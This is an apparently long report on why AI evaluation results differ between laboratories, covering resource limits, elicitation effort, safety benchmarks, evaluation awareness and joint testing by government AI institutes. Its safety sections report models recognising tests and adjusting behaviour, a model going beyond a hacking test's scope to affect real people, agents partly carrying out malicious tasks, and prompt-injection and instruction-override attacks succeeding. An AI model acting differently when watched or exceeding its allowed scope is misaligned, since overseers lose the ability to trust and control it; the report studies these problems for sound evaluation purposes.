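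Raising the resource limit to three times the specification prevented many crashes but did not significantly change the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, scores rose faster than crashes fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. The memory limit therefore affects which models do well as well as how high the scores are.

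A single template field for memory could easily mislead, because a container has both a guaranteed amount and a hard limit. Anthropic had set both to the specified amount, while the host used for the official leaderboard let containers exceed it temporarily. Either could truthfully have reported following the specification. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state the two numbers separately for each task and choose them so that scores at the lower and upper values agree within random error.

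The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processing power and memory for each task in version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. An earlier update, released in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026), changed 28 tasks. Some of the largest gains came on tasks that agents had failed because of mismatched resources or faulty specifications. These revisions make results from different laboratories easier to compare if the laboratories use the same version and record its number.

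Memory has a smaller effect on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. It needed ten runs on each of 227 problems to detect that difference. A single run would probably have missed it, since Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The largest gaps between Starace's scaffolds are far too big to be noise, but many differences on public leaderboards could be noise. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of any lead under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

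Time limits are harder to match than memory. If a host takes longer to reply when it is busy, an agent with a fixed time limit can complete fewer steps. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day and thinks this is probably why, though it has not measured the effect. An outside tester can record when each run took place and spread runs over several days, but cannot control the host's traffic.

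Internet access can change what a test measures. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, whose problems come from real software projects. In 63% of them, the agent had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' version history, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A yes-or-no field for internet access would be among the easiest to fill in on a template and among the most informative. A partial restriction needs more detail, such as a list of the sites the agent could reach.

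A token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write during a task, is also easy to record if the tester sets it. Effort is harder to record with some commercial agent tools, because they adjust the model's reasoning effort during the task. According to Epoch AI, an evaluator cannot always see or correct these adjustments. Recording the tool's name and version might let another laboratory repeat the run, but nobody outside the company that makes the tool would know how much effort the model had used.

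### Weeks of tuning

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a test, for example by improving its prompts, tools and budget. It can take much longer than running the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on the scaffolding for OpenAI's o1, and about the same for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the other models, it reused the same scaffolding with at most minor changes.

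At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 120 hours of tuning for each of the two models. STEP's worked example took ten person-hours to write, so documenting a tuned evaluation would probably take much less time than tuning it.

METR calls its results a reasonable lower bound and says some models may be more capable than the figures suggest. Unequal elicitation effort also makes the models harder to compare, although it did not decide their ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received only light tuning and still solved 58% of the tasks in HCAST, one of METR's test suites, compared with 54% for o1. More tuning might have raised its score, but it is hard to guess by how much. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

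Underestimating a model is particularly serious in tests for dangerous abilities, because a determined user may put in more effort than the tester did. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* starts from this problem, arguing that testers need to evaluate models at the upper limit of their abilities and that many methods can improve a model's performance after training, from carefully written prompts to outside tools. A shared protocol could make two laboratories' elicitation more alike, but Qian and colleagues' repeated builds suggest that the results could still differ considerably.

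A template can record an evaluation's final settings and at least some of the search that found them. Qian and colleagues logged this search. Their builders tested a scaffold on the sample questions about five times on average, and the score rose by 22 points from the first test to the best one. Engineers who tune a scaffold by hand could keep a similar log, since ordinary version-control software stores every version they save. They would need to add each version's score, the tasks they used for tuning and their reason for stopping.

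This log helps readers judge whether the score is inflated or whether the model could have done better. A laboratory that only wants to reproduce the score needs just the final code and settings.

Testers inflate a score when they try many scaffolds on the benchmark itself and report the best result, much as a graphene group might publish only its best device. Suppose 20 scaffolds are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 scores will, on average, be about 2.8 points too high. Qian and colleagues limited this problem by tuning on a small sample of the questions. The best score on the sample was on average only 2.1 points higher than the score on the full set. A template could have testers report how many versions they tried and whether they tuned on the same tasks that they used for the final score.

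It is harder to tell from a log whether a model could have done better. Hours of work are a poor indicator. In Qian and colleagues' data, the number of times a builder tested its scaffold was barely correlated with the final score (0.17), and the quality of the builder mattered far more. A list of scores after each change is more useful because it shows whether scores were still rising when the work stopped. But scores may level off only because the testers ran out of ideas. In METR's tests, most models stopped improving well before they reached their token limits, but METR expected that other techniques, such as making several attempts and keeping the best, could still raise the scores.

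The results of a search may not carry over to another model. Planner-then-executor was the best of Starace's scaffolds for Gemini and the worst for Haiku. A laboratory that receives a complete log of the search can skip the ideas that failed for technical reasons, but it will have to retest the rest on its own model.

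## Why safety results are harder to reproduce than capability results

The bookshelf problem has one right answer, and a model that can solve it has no obvious reason to answer differently in a test than in ordinary use. A safety evaluation measures how a model behaves, for instance whether it shows prejudice, flatters the user or helps with something dangerous, so the tester must decide which behaviour counts as safe. The developer may also have added safeguards, such as filters that block some requests, which can be on or off during the test. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Prompts, hosts, graders and scaffolds also affect safety scores, as they do capability scores.

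### Deciding what counts as safe

BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. Suppose a passage describes an older and a younger job applicant, and the model has to answer which one was forgetful. If the passage doesn't include that information, the correct answer is "unknown", because picking the older applicant relies on a stereotype. If the passage adds that the younger applicant forgot the interview, "unknown" is wrong. A model that always answered "unknown" would appear unbiased on the ambiguous passages but get all the others wrong.

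Gringras (2026) found a milder version of this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* after adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviews the first answer for bias and errors. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous passages but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contained the answer. A laboratory that reported only the results on ambiguous passages would conclude that the critic makes models slightly safer.

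Graders again agreed less when there was no answer key. Gringras had GPT-5.2 mark about 50 responses from each of four benchmarks a second time and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.93 on BBQ and 0.95 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, since both have a key. It was 0.49 on a benchmark that tests whether the model was right to refuse a request. The samples are small, but the choice of grader mattered. Grading with a simple program that looks for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

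A benchmark can measure something other than the behaviour it is named after. Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, then realised that they were factual questions about how AI models work. Gringras replaced them in the sycophancy test but kept them as a control.

### Six models in four configurations

The main experiment tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 2,617 items. The items came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, a new set of sycophancy questions, and a set of harmful and harmful-sounding requests. The model should refuse the harmful requests and answer the ones that only sound harmful. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis in advance and analysed 60,112 responses.

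Each model answered in four configurations: directly, in a ReAct loop, with the critic, and in a map-reduce scaffold. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate model calls (workers) each answer one part, and a final call combines the answers.

Across all benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% in the ReAct loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and only map-reduce differed from direct responses by more than that.

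The averages hide large differences between models. Map-reduce lowered the overall score by about 15 points for Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 but raised it by about 1 point for Llama 4. On the sycophancy questions, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, while the average over all models rose by only 0.4. Depending on which of these two models it tested, a laboratory that tested only one could have reported with some confidence either that map-reduce makes models more sycophantic or that it makes them less so.

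The wording inside a scaffold also affects results. In a follow-up on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how forcefully the review prompt was worded to make the model look for bias. The most forceful version lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. A sheet with only the entry "with a review step" would not distinguish between the versions.

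Some settings differed from the plan. About 2,000 sycophancy responses meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras excluded them. A configuration error also limited every response to 1,024 tokens (fragments of text), although the plan allowed 2,048 for the scaffolds. As with the tolerance rule in Sarkar's audit, a tester who copied the plan into a template would have recorded both settings incorrectly.

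Gringras also discloses a conflict of interest. Opus 4.6 did most of the work of building the test software and was one of the models tested. Without Opus's results, the loss from map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear. Gringras has released the code and asks an independent team to repeat the study with software built by a different model.

### Missing answer options

Much of the map-reduce effect came from a change in the questions. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, but when the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, the options appeared in 75 inputs to the splitting step but in at most five inputs at any worker position. The workers were therefore usually answering an open-ended question, and the final call had to match their answers to options missing from their inputs.

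Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
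| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, nearly all of the apparent loss of safety disappeared. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the options alone may not explain the recovery. Even so, the original 7.3-point drop should not be read as a change in the models' values. Someone who ran these benchmarks on a map-reduce system would still get the lower score.

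A separate experiment compared formats directly, using matched multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions. It included MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Without the multiple-choice options, the models looked safer but less knowledgeable. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and grader. The gaps were large enough to change the sycophancy ranking. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version, scoring 57% to Opus's 42%, but Opus led 75% to 60% in the open-ended version.

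Even if a template has a field for the format, a tester could truthfully enter "multiple choice, map-reduce scaffold" without revealing that the workers received no answer choices. Readers would need the scaffold's code or the transcripts to find that out.

### Why a single safety score is unreliable

Gringras advises against using a single overall safety score to decide whether to release a model, partly because the benchmarks define safety so differently. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, about 33 times as much as the choice of scaffold.

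A combined score also depends on how the tester weights its parts. Gringras's overall percentages weight every response equally, so BBQ and TruthfulQA, which have the most questions, make up more than 60% of the total. Map-reduce also lowered scores most on these two benchmarks. Another laboratory could give each benchmark equal weight and report a different effect from the same marks.

Gringras estimated the reliability of the combined score at 0.25, on a 0-to-1 scale similar to the one Hardy and colleagues used for model rankings. The 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from completely unreliable to quite reliable. More questions from the same four benchmarks would not resolve this uncertainty, which is largely about whether other benchmarks would agree. A template for safety results should therefore include a separate score for each benchmark in each configuration.

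### Refusals and the wording around them

Many safety evaluations count how often a model refuses. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 prompts about protein design in 47 matched sets of three. The task in each set stays the same, but the protein is harmless in one prompt, borderline in another and open to misuse in the third. They gave each prompt to 19 models five times. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

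Every model received the same system prompt, which called it a helpful research assistant and did not mention safety. To test how much this wording mattered, the group tried four alternatives on 36 of the prompts with five models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

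The developers ranked in the same order under all four alternatives. Two laboratories with different standing instructions might therefore agree about whose models refuse most but disagree by tens of points about how often. If a regulator set a minimum refusal rate, whether a model passed could depend on which sentence the laboratory used.

Anthropic's models may have been so stable because many of the refusals came from outside the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the models' outright refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests a standard response from Anthropic's servers. If so, the refusal rate depends partly on how the tester accessed the model. Alternatively, these models may already have refused nearly all of the 36 prompts, which would have left little room for change.

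Laboratories must also agree on what counts as a refusal. Nine of 18 leading models often hedged but still gave some help with the riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no count of refusals cannot show. Weidener and colleagues had three language models rate each reply on a scale of compliance. When all three disagreed, they used the most restrictive label. A laboratory that broke ties differently would get somewhat different figures from identical replies.

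A model that refuses more often is not always safer. Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Suppose one model refuses 90% of risky prompts and 85% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and 5%. The first refuses more, but its J is 0.05, compared with 0.75 for the second. In their results, Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

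### Safeguards on or off

Testers measuring the most harm a model could do often ask the developer to switch off its safeguards, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes as standard for evaluations of hacking ability. Those testing how safe a product is for the public should leave the safeguards on. Both groups can report results under the same model name, but neither result predicts the other.

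A test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what the record needs to contain. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the safeguards Anthropic puts on generally released models were off, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

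AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, so a rerun under its current practice would be a different experiment. Most outside laboratories could not repeat the original either, because they can only use models with the safeguards on. Recording both conditions in a template would not give these laboratories access to models without safeguards.

Chance also matters more when the behaviour is uncommon and each run is expensive. If the true rate were nine in 43 and the runs were independent, a second laboratory that copied everything perfectly would usually see the behaviour in 4 to 14 of its 43 runs. It might report half the rate, or one and a half times the rate, even with no hidden inputs.

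### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model treats its situation as a test. It depends on how the model interprets everything in its context, including the wording of the task, so the tester can't set it the way they set a temperature or a memory limit.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) varied that wording for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave it tasks such as arithmetic, code repair and finding citations, and wrote each task in two ways. One version resembled an exam, with a marking scheme and a request to show the working, and the other an ordinary request for just the answer. They ran the model on their own machine with a fixed seed, and repeated runs gave identical output, so random variation on a server cannot explain the differences between the two versions.

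The exam wording made the reasoning longer, by hundreds of characters in some cases and more than a thousand in others. The model also gave only the answer less often when it was supposed to. Accuracy improved little or inconsistently. In code repair, the model followed the required answer format better, but its repairs were no better.

This is weak evidence about awareness, because a model told to show its working will write more whether or not it suspects a test. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure whether the model thought it was being tested, but they did show that exam-like wording can change how a model answers when the task, seed and machine stay the same.

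AISI has measured awareness more directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. It also counted how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%.

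Even counting how often a model mentions being tested requires a written rule. The program that ran the test could rewind a conversation and try again, creating a new branch, and it often did so after the model refused or mentioned a test. Suppose a run has three branches and the model mentions a test only in the first. The awareness rate is 100% if a mention in any branch counts, 33% if the tester averages over branches, and 0% if only the last branch counts. Souly and colleagues report the three measures separately.

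The rate can be far higher in newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also relates this finding. The tests were different, so the increase from 17% or 36% cannot be attributed to the models alone.

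A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts a judging model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Nobody can correct a safety score for awareness without that information.

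Laboratories can agree on how a model behaves and still disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two laboratories disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated.

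### Identical sheets and different environments

Two laboratories could fill in the same template with the same model, settings, task and safeguards, yet get different results because one simulates a workplace more convincingly. The model might detect the simulation in only one laboratory and behave more carefully there.

Souly and colleagues ran the same sabotage scenarios in the standard version of Petri, an open-source testing tool, and in their own version, which imitates a real coding assistant. In the more realistic version, every model they tested said less often that it might be in a test. When asked which of two transcripts looked less like an evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 picked the one from the realistic version 74% of the time.

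A template that required the exact code would distinguish these two environments, but part of the environment would still be new in every run, because Petri uses a language model to play the user and invent the results of the tested model's actions. With too little guidance, the simulating model can invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results.

The simulator can also change the task. Souly and colleagues told the simulator to look for bad behaviour, and it sometimes turned a harmless job, improving a model's mathematics, into training the model to do pupils' homework instead of teaching them. The models being tested sometimes refused this, and the group then removed the instruction from some scenarios. Two laboratories whose templates both said "improve mathematical performance" could have reported different refusal rates because of one line in the simulator's instructions.

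A realistic environment may not be enough to hide a test from a model. To separate the effect of the environment from that of the task, Souly and colleagues took real coding sessions by AISI staff and recreated the tasks in their simulator. The best model could tell real sessions from simulated ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise because the task looked like a test. Even in a realistic simulated workplace, a laboratory may have to ask the model to do something that rarely comes up in real work.

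Nobody has yet shown that a difference in realism alone changes a safety result between laboratories. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, so their study could not show that awareness of being tested reduces it. A good test would run the same scenarios in a more realistic and a less realistic environment and measure a behaviour that models show fairly often, such as refusing a task.

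### What transcripts can and cannot settle

Publishing full transcripts is the best response to this worry. Another laboratory can then count how often the model mentions being tested, look for tool results that seem fake, and have a model judge which environment seems more artificial. It can also check whether the model behaved differently in the runs where it mentioned a test. This comparison needs care because an alarming scenario may both raise the model's suspicion and discourage bad behaviour, but it still provides more information than any summary field could.

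Transcripts are not always complete, however. Even at a government institute, Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers understand what models are doing have weakened, some faster than AISI expected.

A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how tools for reading a model's internal activity showed an earlier Mythos model doing this and adjusting its behaviour. An outside laboratory with only the transcript would see nothing unusual. Repeating the analysis requires access to the model's internals, which developers of private models seldom give.

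The same article reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. More complete documentation would not have resolved that doubt. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, and to leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments.

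A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated AISI's hacking test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret, because two laboratories can reproduce it and still not know what the model would do outside a test.

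## What happened when several institutes ran the same test

Most of the studies so far changed one input at a time within a single laboratory. Government institutes have also run the same tests separately and compared their results, which is the nearest AI evaluation has come to an interlaboratory comparison. These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Only two or three institutes ran the tests that can be compared directly, whereas seventeen laboratories took part in the Raman comparison for graphene.

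### A 6.5-point gap on school maths

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed), describes the first exercise, which ran in October and November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that is now long out of date. They met weekly and wrote down choices such as the temperature and the limit on output length.

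One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, the source of the bookshelf problem. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Even so, the US reported a score of 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%.

Chance cannot explain the gap between the US and Singapore. For a score p on N questions, the standard error is

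√(p(1 − p)/N)

GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions. For a test of that size, the formula gives margins of 0.5 points for the US and 0.6 for the UK, which match the margins they reported. Singapore reported no margin, but the formula gives 0.8 points. The standard error of the difference between the US and Singapore scores is √(0.51² + 0.83²), or about 0.97 points, so the gap of 6.5 points is 6.7 standard errors.

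The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together to find the cause. They traced the differences to the token limit and to the code that extracts the final answer. Either can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. If the limit cuts off the bookshelf problem after "31 + 50 + 45", the grader has no total to mark. If the model ends with "188 mm for all 4 books" and the code takes the last number, it records 4 instead of 188.

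Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%, a change of about 83 questions. The standard deviation of the three institutes' scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. The institutes had been documenting output length, among other settings, but they still needed the code and transcripts to work out what had gone wrong.

The UK's score remained 1.6 points below that of the US, or about two standard errors by the same calculation. That could be chance, but the calculation treats the two scores as coming from separate samples of questions. If both institutes used the full test set, a better method is to look only at the questions where only one recorded a correct answer. The gap in standard errors is then the difference between the two institutes' numbers of correct answers on those questions, divided by the square root of the number of those questions.

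The UK's run had about 69 wrong answers and the US run about 48, a difference of 21. If the UK's run failed every question that the US run failed, the two disagreed on only 21 questions, and the gap is 21/√21, or 4.6 standard errors. If they had no failures in common, they disagreed on 117 questions, and the gap is 1.9 standard errors. A small real difference may therefore remain, perhaps because the UK used different worked examples. Checking this would require the answer-by-answer logs, because the published totals don't show which questions both runs failed.

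### Three prompts for a reading test

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US wrote more prescriptive instructions, spent extra time tuning them, had the model reason before answering, and got 82.7.

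These scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

On SQuAD2.0, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's. Suppose the reference answer has two words and the model replies with a correct eight-word sentence that contains both. Recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so the F1 score is 0.4. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible can therefore raise its score even if it understands the passage no better.

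The written settings explained why these scores differed, so nobody had to look for a fault. But nobody could tell from them which change mattered most, because the US had changed the instructions and added the reasoning at the same time. None of the three scores is wrong. The US score is closer to the best the model can do, and the UK score is closer to what a user with a plain prompt would get.

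### Ten languages and two opinions of the same answer

In the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, in February 2025, members agreed on the prompts and used a single testing program from the start. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review and saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results.

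The other part tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, a third model judged the answers, and people at the member institutes then marked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages. The highest disagreement rate was 18.9%, in Japanese.

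The disagreement between the human annotators and the judge could change a headline result. Of 400 Japanese answers from one of the models, people found 81 unacceptable and the judge only 41. Two laboratories with identical transcripts could have reported that about 20% or about 10% of the answers were unacceptable, depending on whether people or the judge marked them. The judge often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful details. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with it more often.

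Japan reran the Japanese tests with the same settings on a slightly different system. Like Singapore, it found weaker protection in Japanese than in English against prompts that try to override a model's instructions. For one model, these attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

Human annotators also disagreed with one another. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on, but the French annotator thought it was detailed enough to be harmful. Canada's annotators pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for illegal behavior in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

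Singapore had written a detailed guide for annotators, but it did not cover every such case. Members settled some of them through discussion and added a "not applicable" label as a result.

### Agents, judges and broken machines

The third exercise moved on to agents. The network published a summary in July 2025, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. In one part, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks involved requests for help with fraud, and others gave the agent a chance to leak private information. Two judging models and human annotators marked each run.

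UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement with people of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent for going along with part of the request, while some judges passed it because it had not finished the task.

The rate of disagreement also depended heavily on the task. In 25 English tasks, a tool returned text containing a hidden malicious instruction. Japan's annotators passed one agent on 84% of these tasks, but a judging model passed it on 28%. On tasks of the same kind in Farsi, Canada's annotators disagreed with one judging model 4% of the time. A judging model's average agreement rate is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on a particular set of tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation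 and Science now advises testers to check automatic marking against people's judgements on a representative sample.

France noticed an avoidable source of error in the judge's prompt, which asked the judge to work out whether the user was malicious before marking the run, although the testers already knew. France wrote and tested a version without this question.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, Model E and Model F in the report, on hacking challenges. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each institute then changed different settings, so the results are better evidence about the effects of those settings than about how much results vary between institutes.

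Changing the prompt had a modest effect at most. One alternative asked for more reasoning and another included a worked example. On InterCode, a set of 79 tasks, these prompts lowered the models' average scores by 1 to 6 points. When Seah and colleagues analysed all the results together, the prompt had no significant effect.

When the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39%, while Model F's changed much less. Seah and colleagues suspect that two other sampling settings explain the difference. At each step, Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely text fragments, and the least likely of those were also excluded, whereas Model E had no such limits. Two laboratories that recorded only the temperature would have missed these settings.

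The written findings also contradict each other about which model gets worse at high temperatures. It is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the list of key findings and in UK AISI's summary, so a tester who read only the summary would worry about the wrong model.

Transcripts showed faults in the tests. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, which both models failed all ten times, an agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults may not have caused all of these failures, since an agent could still have solved the tasks in other ways.

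An institute that copied the same task files would have copied the wrong file name too, so matching scores would not have exposed it.

### Two systems for the same twelve tasks

In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea published a more direct comparison, in which each institute built its own test system and ran every task. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, handling a refund or booking a flight. Each institute designed six of them. The agent had to complete each task without passing private information to the wrong person.

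The institutes agreed on the scenarios and on a list of 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each, some for correctness and some for safety. Each institute ran the same three models ten times on every task, for a total of 360 runs. Both used a ReAct loop, and the same fourth model played the user and judged the results.

The rest of the set-up differed. Singapore wrote its own software, used simulated or local tools, and had the user and agent talk in ordinary conversation. Korea built its system on Inspect, a widely used testing program, connected some tasks to live services, and required the agent to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore capped runs at 60 steps, and Korea capped them at 150 messages.

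Each cell in the table gives Singapore's result first and Korea's second, in per cent.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Runs fully correct and safe | Correctness criteria met | Safety criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7 / 15.0 | 80.0 / 82.5 | 85.2 / 87.7 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 / 35.0 | 91.3 / 85.6 | 100.0 / 99.6 |
| Singapore | C | 23.3 / 26.7 | 80.0 / 82.2 | 86.9 / 82.4 |
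| Korea | A | 21.4 / 20.0 | 86.4 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 83.8 |
| Korea | B | 36.4 / 31.7 | 93.5 / 84.5 | 92.7 / 91.2 |
| Korea | C | 19.2 / 18.3 | 89.7 / 74.2 | 84.6 / 80.2 |

Baek and colleagues print the first safety figure as 80.0%, but this must be a slip, because the counts they give, 242 of 284, work out to 85.2%.

The institutes agreed on the main findings. No model was fully correct and safe across all the tasks, and Model B was the safest on both sets. In five of the six rows, the shares of fully correct and safe runs differed by less than 5 points. But each share is based on only about 60 runs, so the standard error of a difference is 7 to 9 points, and real differences of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

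The two systems also agreed on some details. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. Models A and C handled the order almost perfectly in both systems but met only 43% to 58% of the safety criteria. Model B met all of them in both. Since the two systems were built separately, this agreement counts as a successful replication.

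The institutes disagreed about which model did the tasks most correctly. In Singapore's results, Model B met the most correctness criteria on both sets of tasks, while in Korea's, Model A did best on the Korean tasks and overall. The largest gap between the institutes in the table's first column of results is for Model B, which was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs of Singapore's tasks in Singapore but only 21 of 60 in Korea. If the runs were independent, that is a difference of 2.6 standard errors, though one such gap among six comparisons is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison.

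Part of the disagreement about correctness probably comes from how the institutes counted unfinished runs. Singapore excluded 17 runs of the Korean tasks because they reached the step limit, including 5 with Model B and 8 with Model C. In every run it counted with those two models, the agent met at least one correctness criterion. Korea excluded no runs, and the agent met none of the criteria in 6 of its runs with Model B and 9 with Model C.

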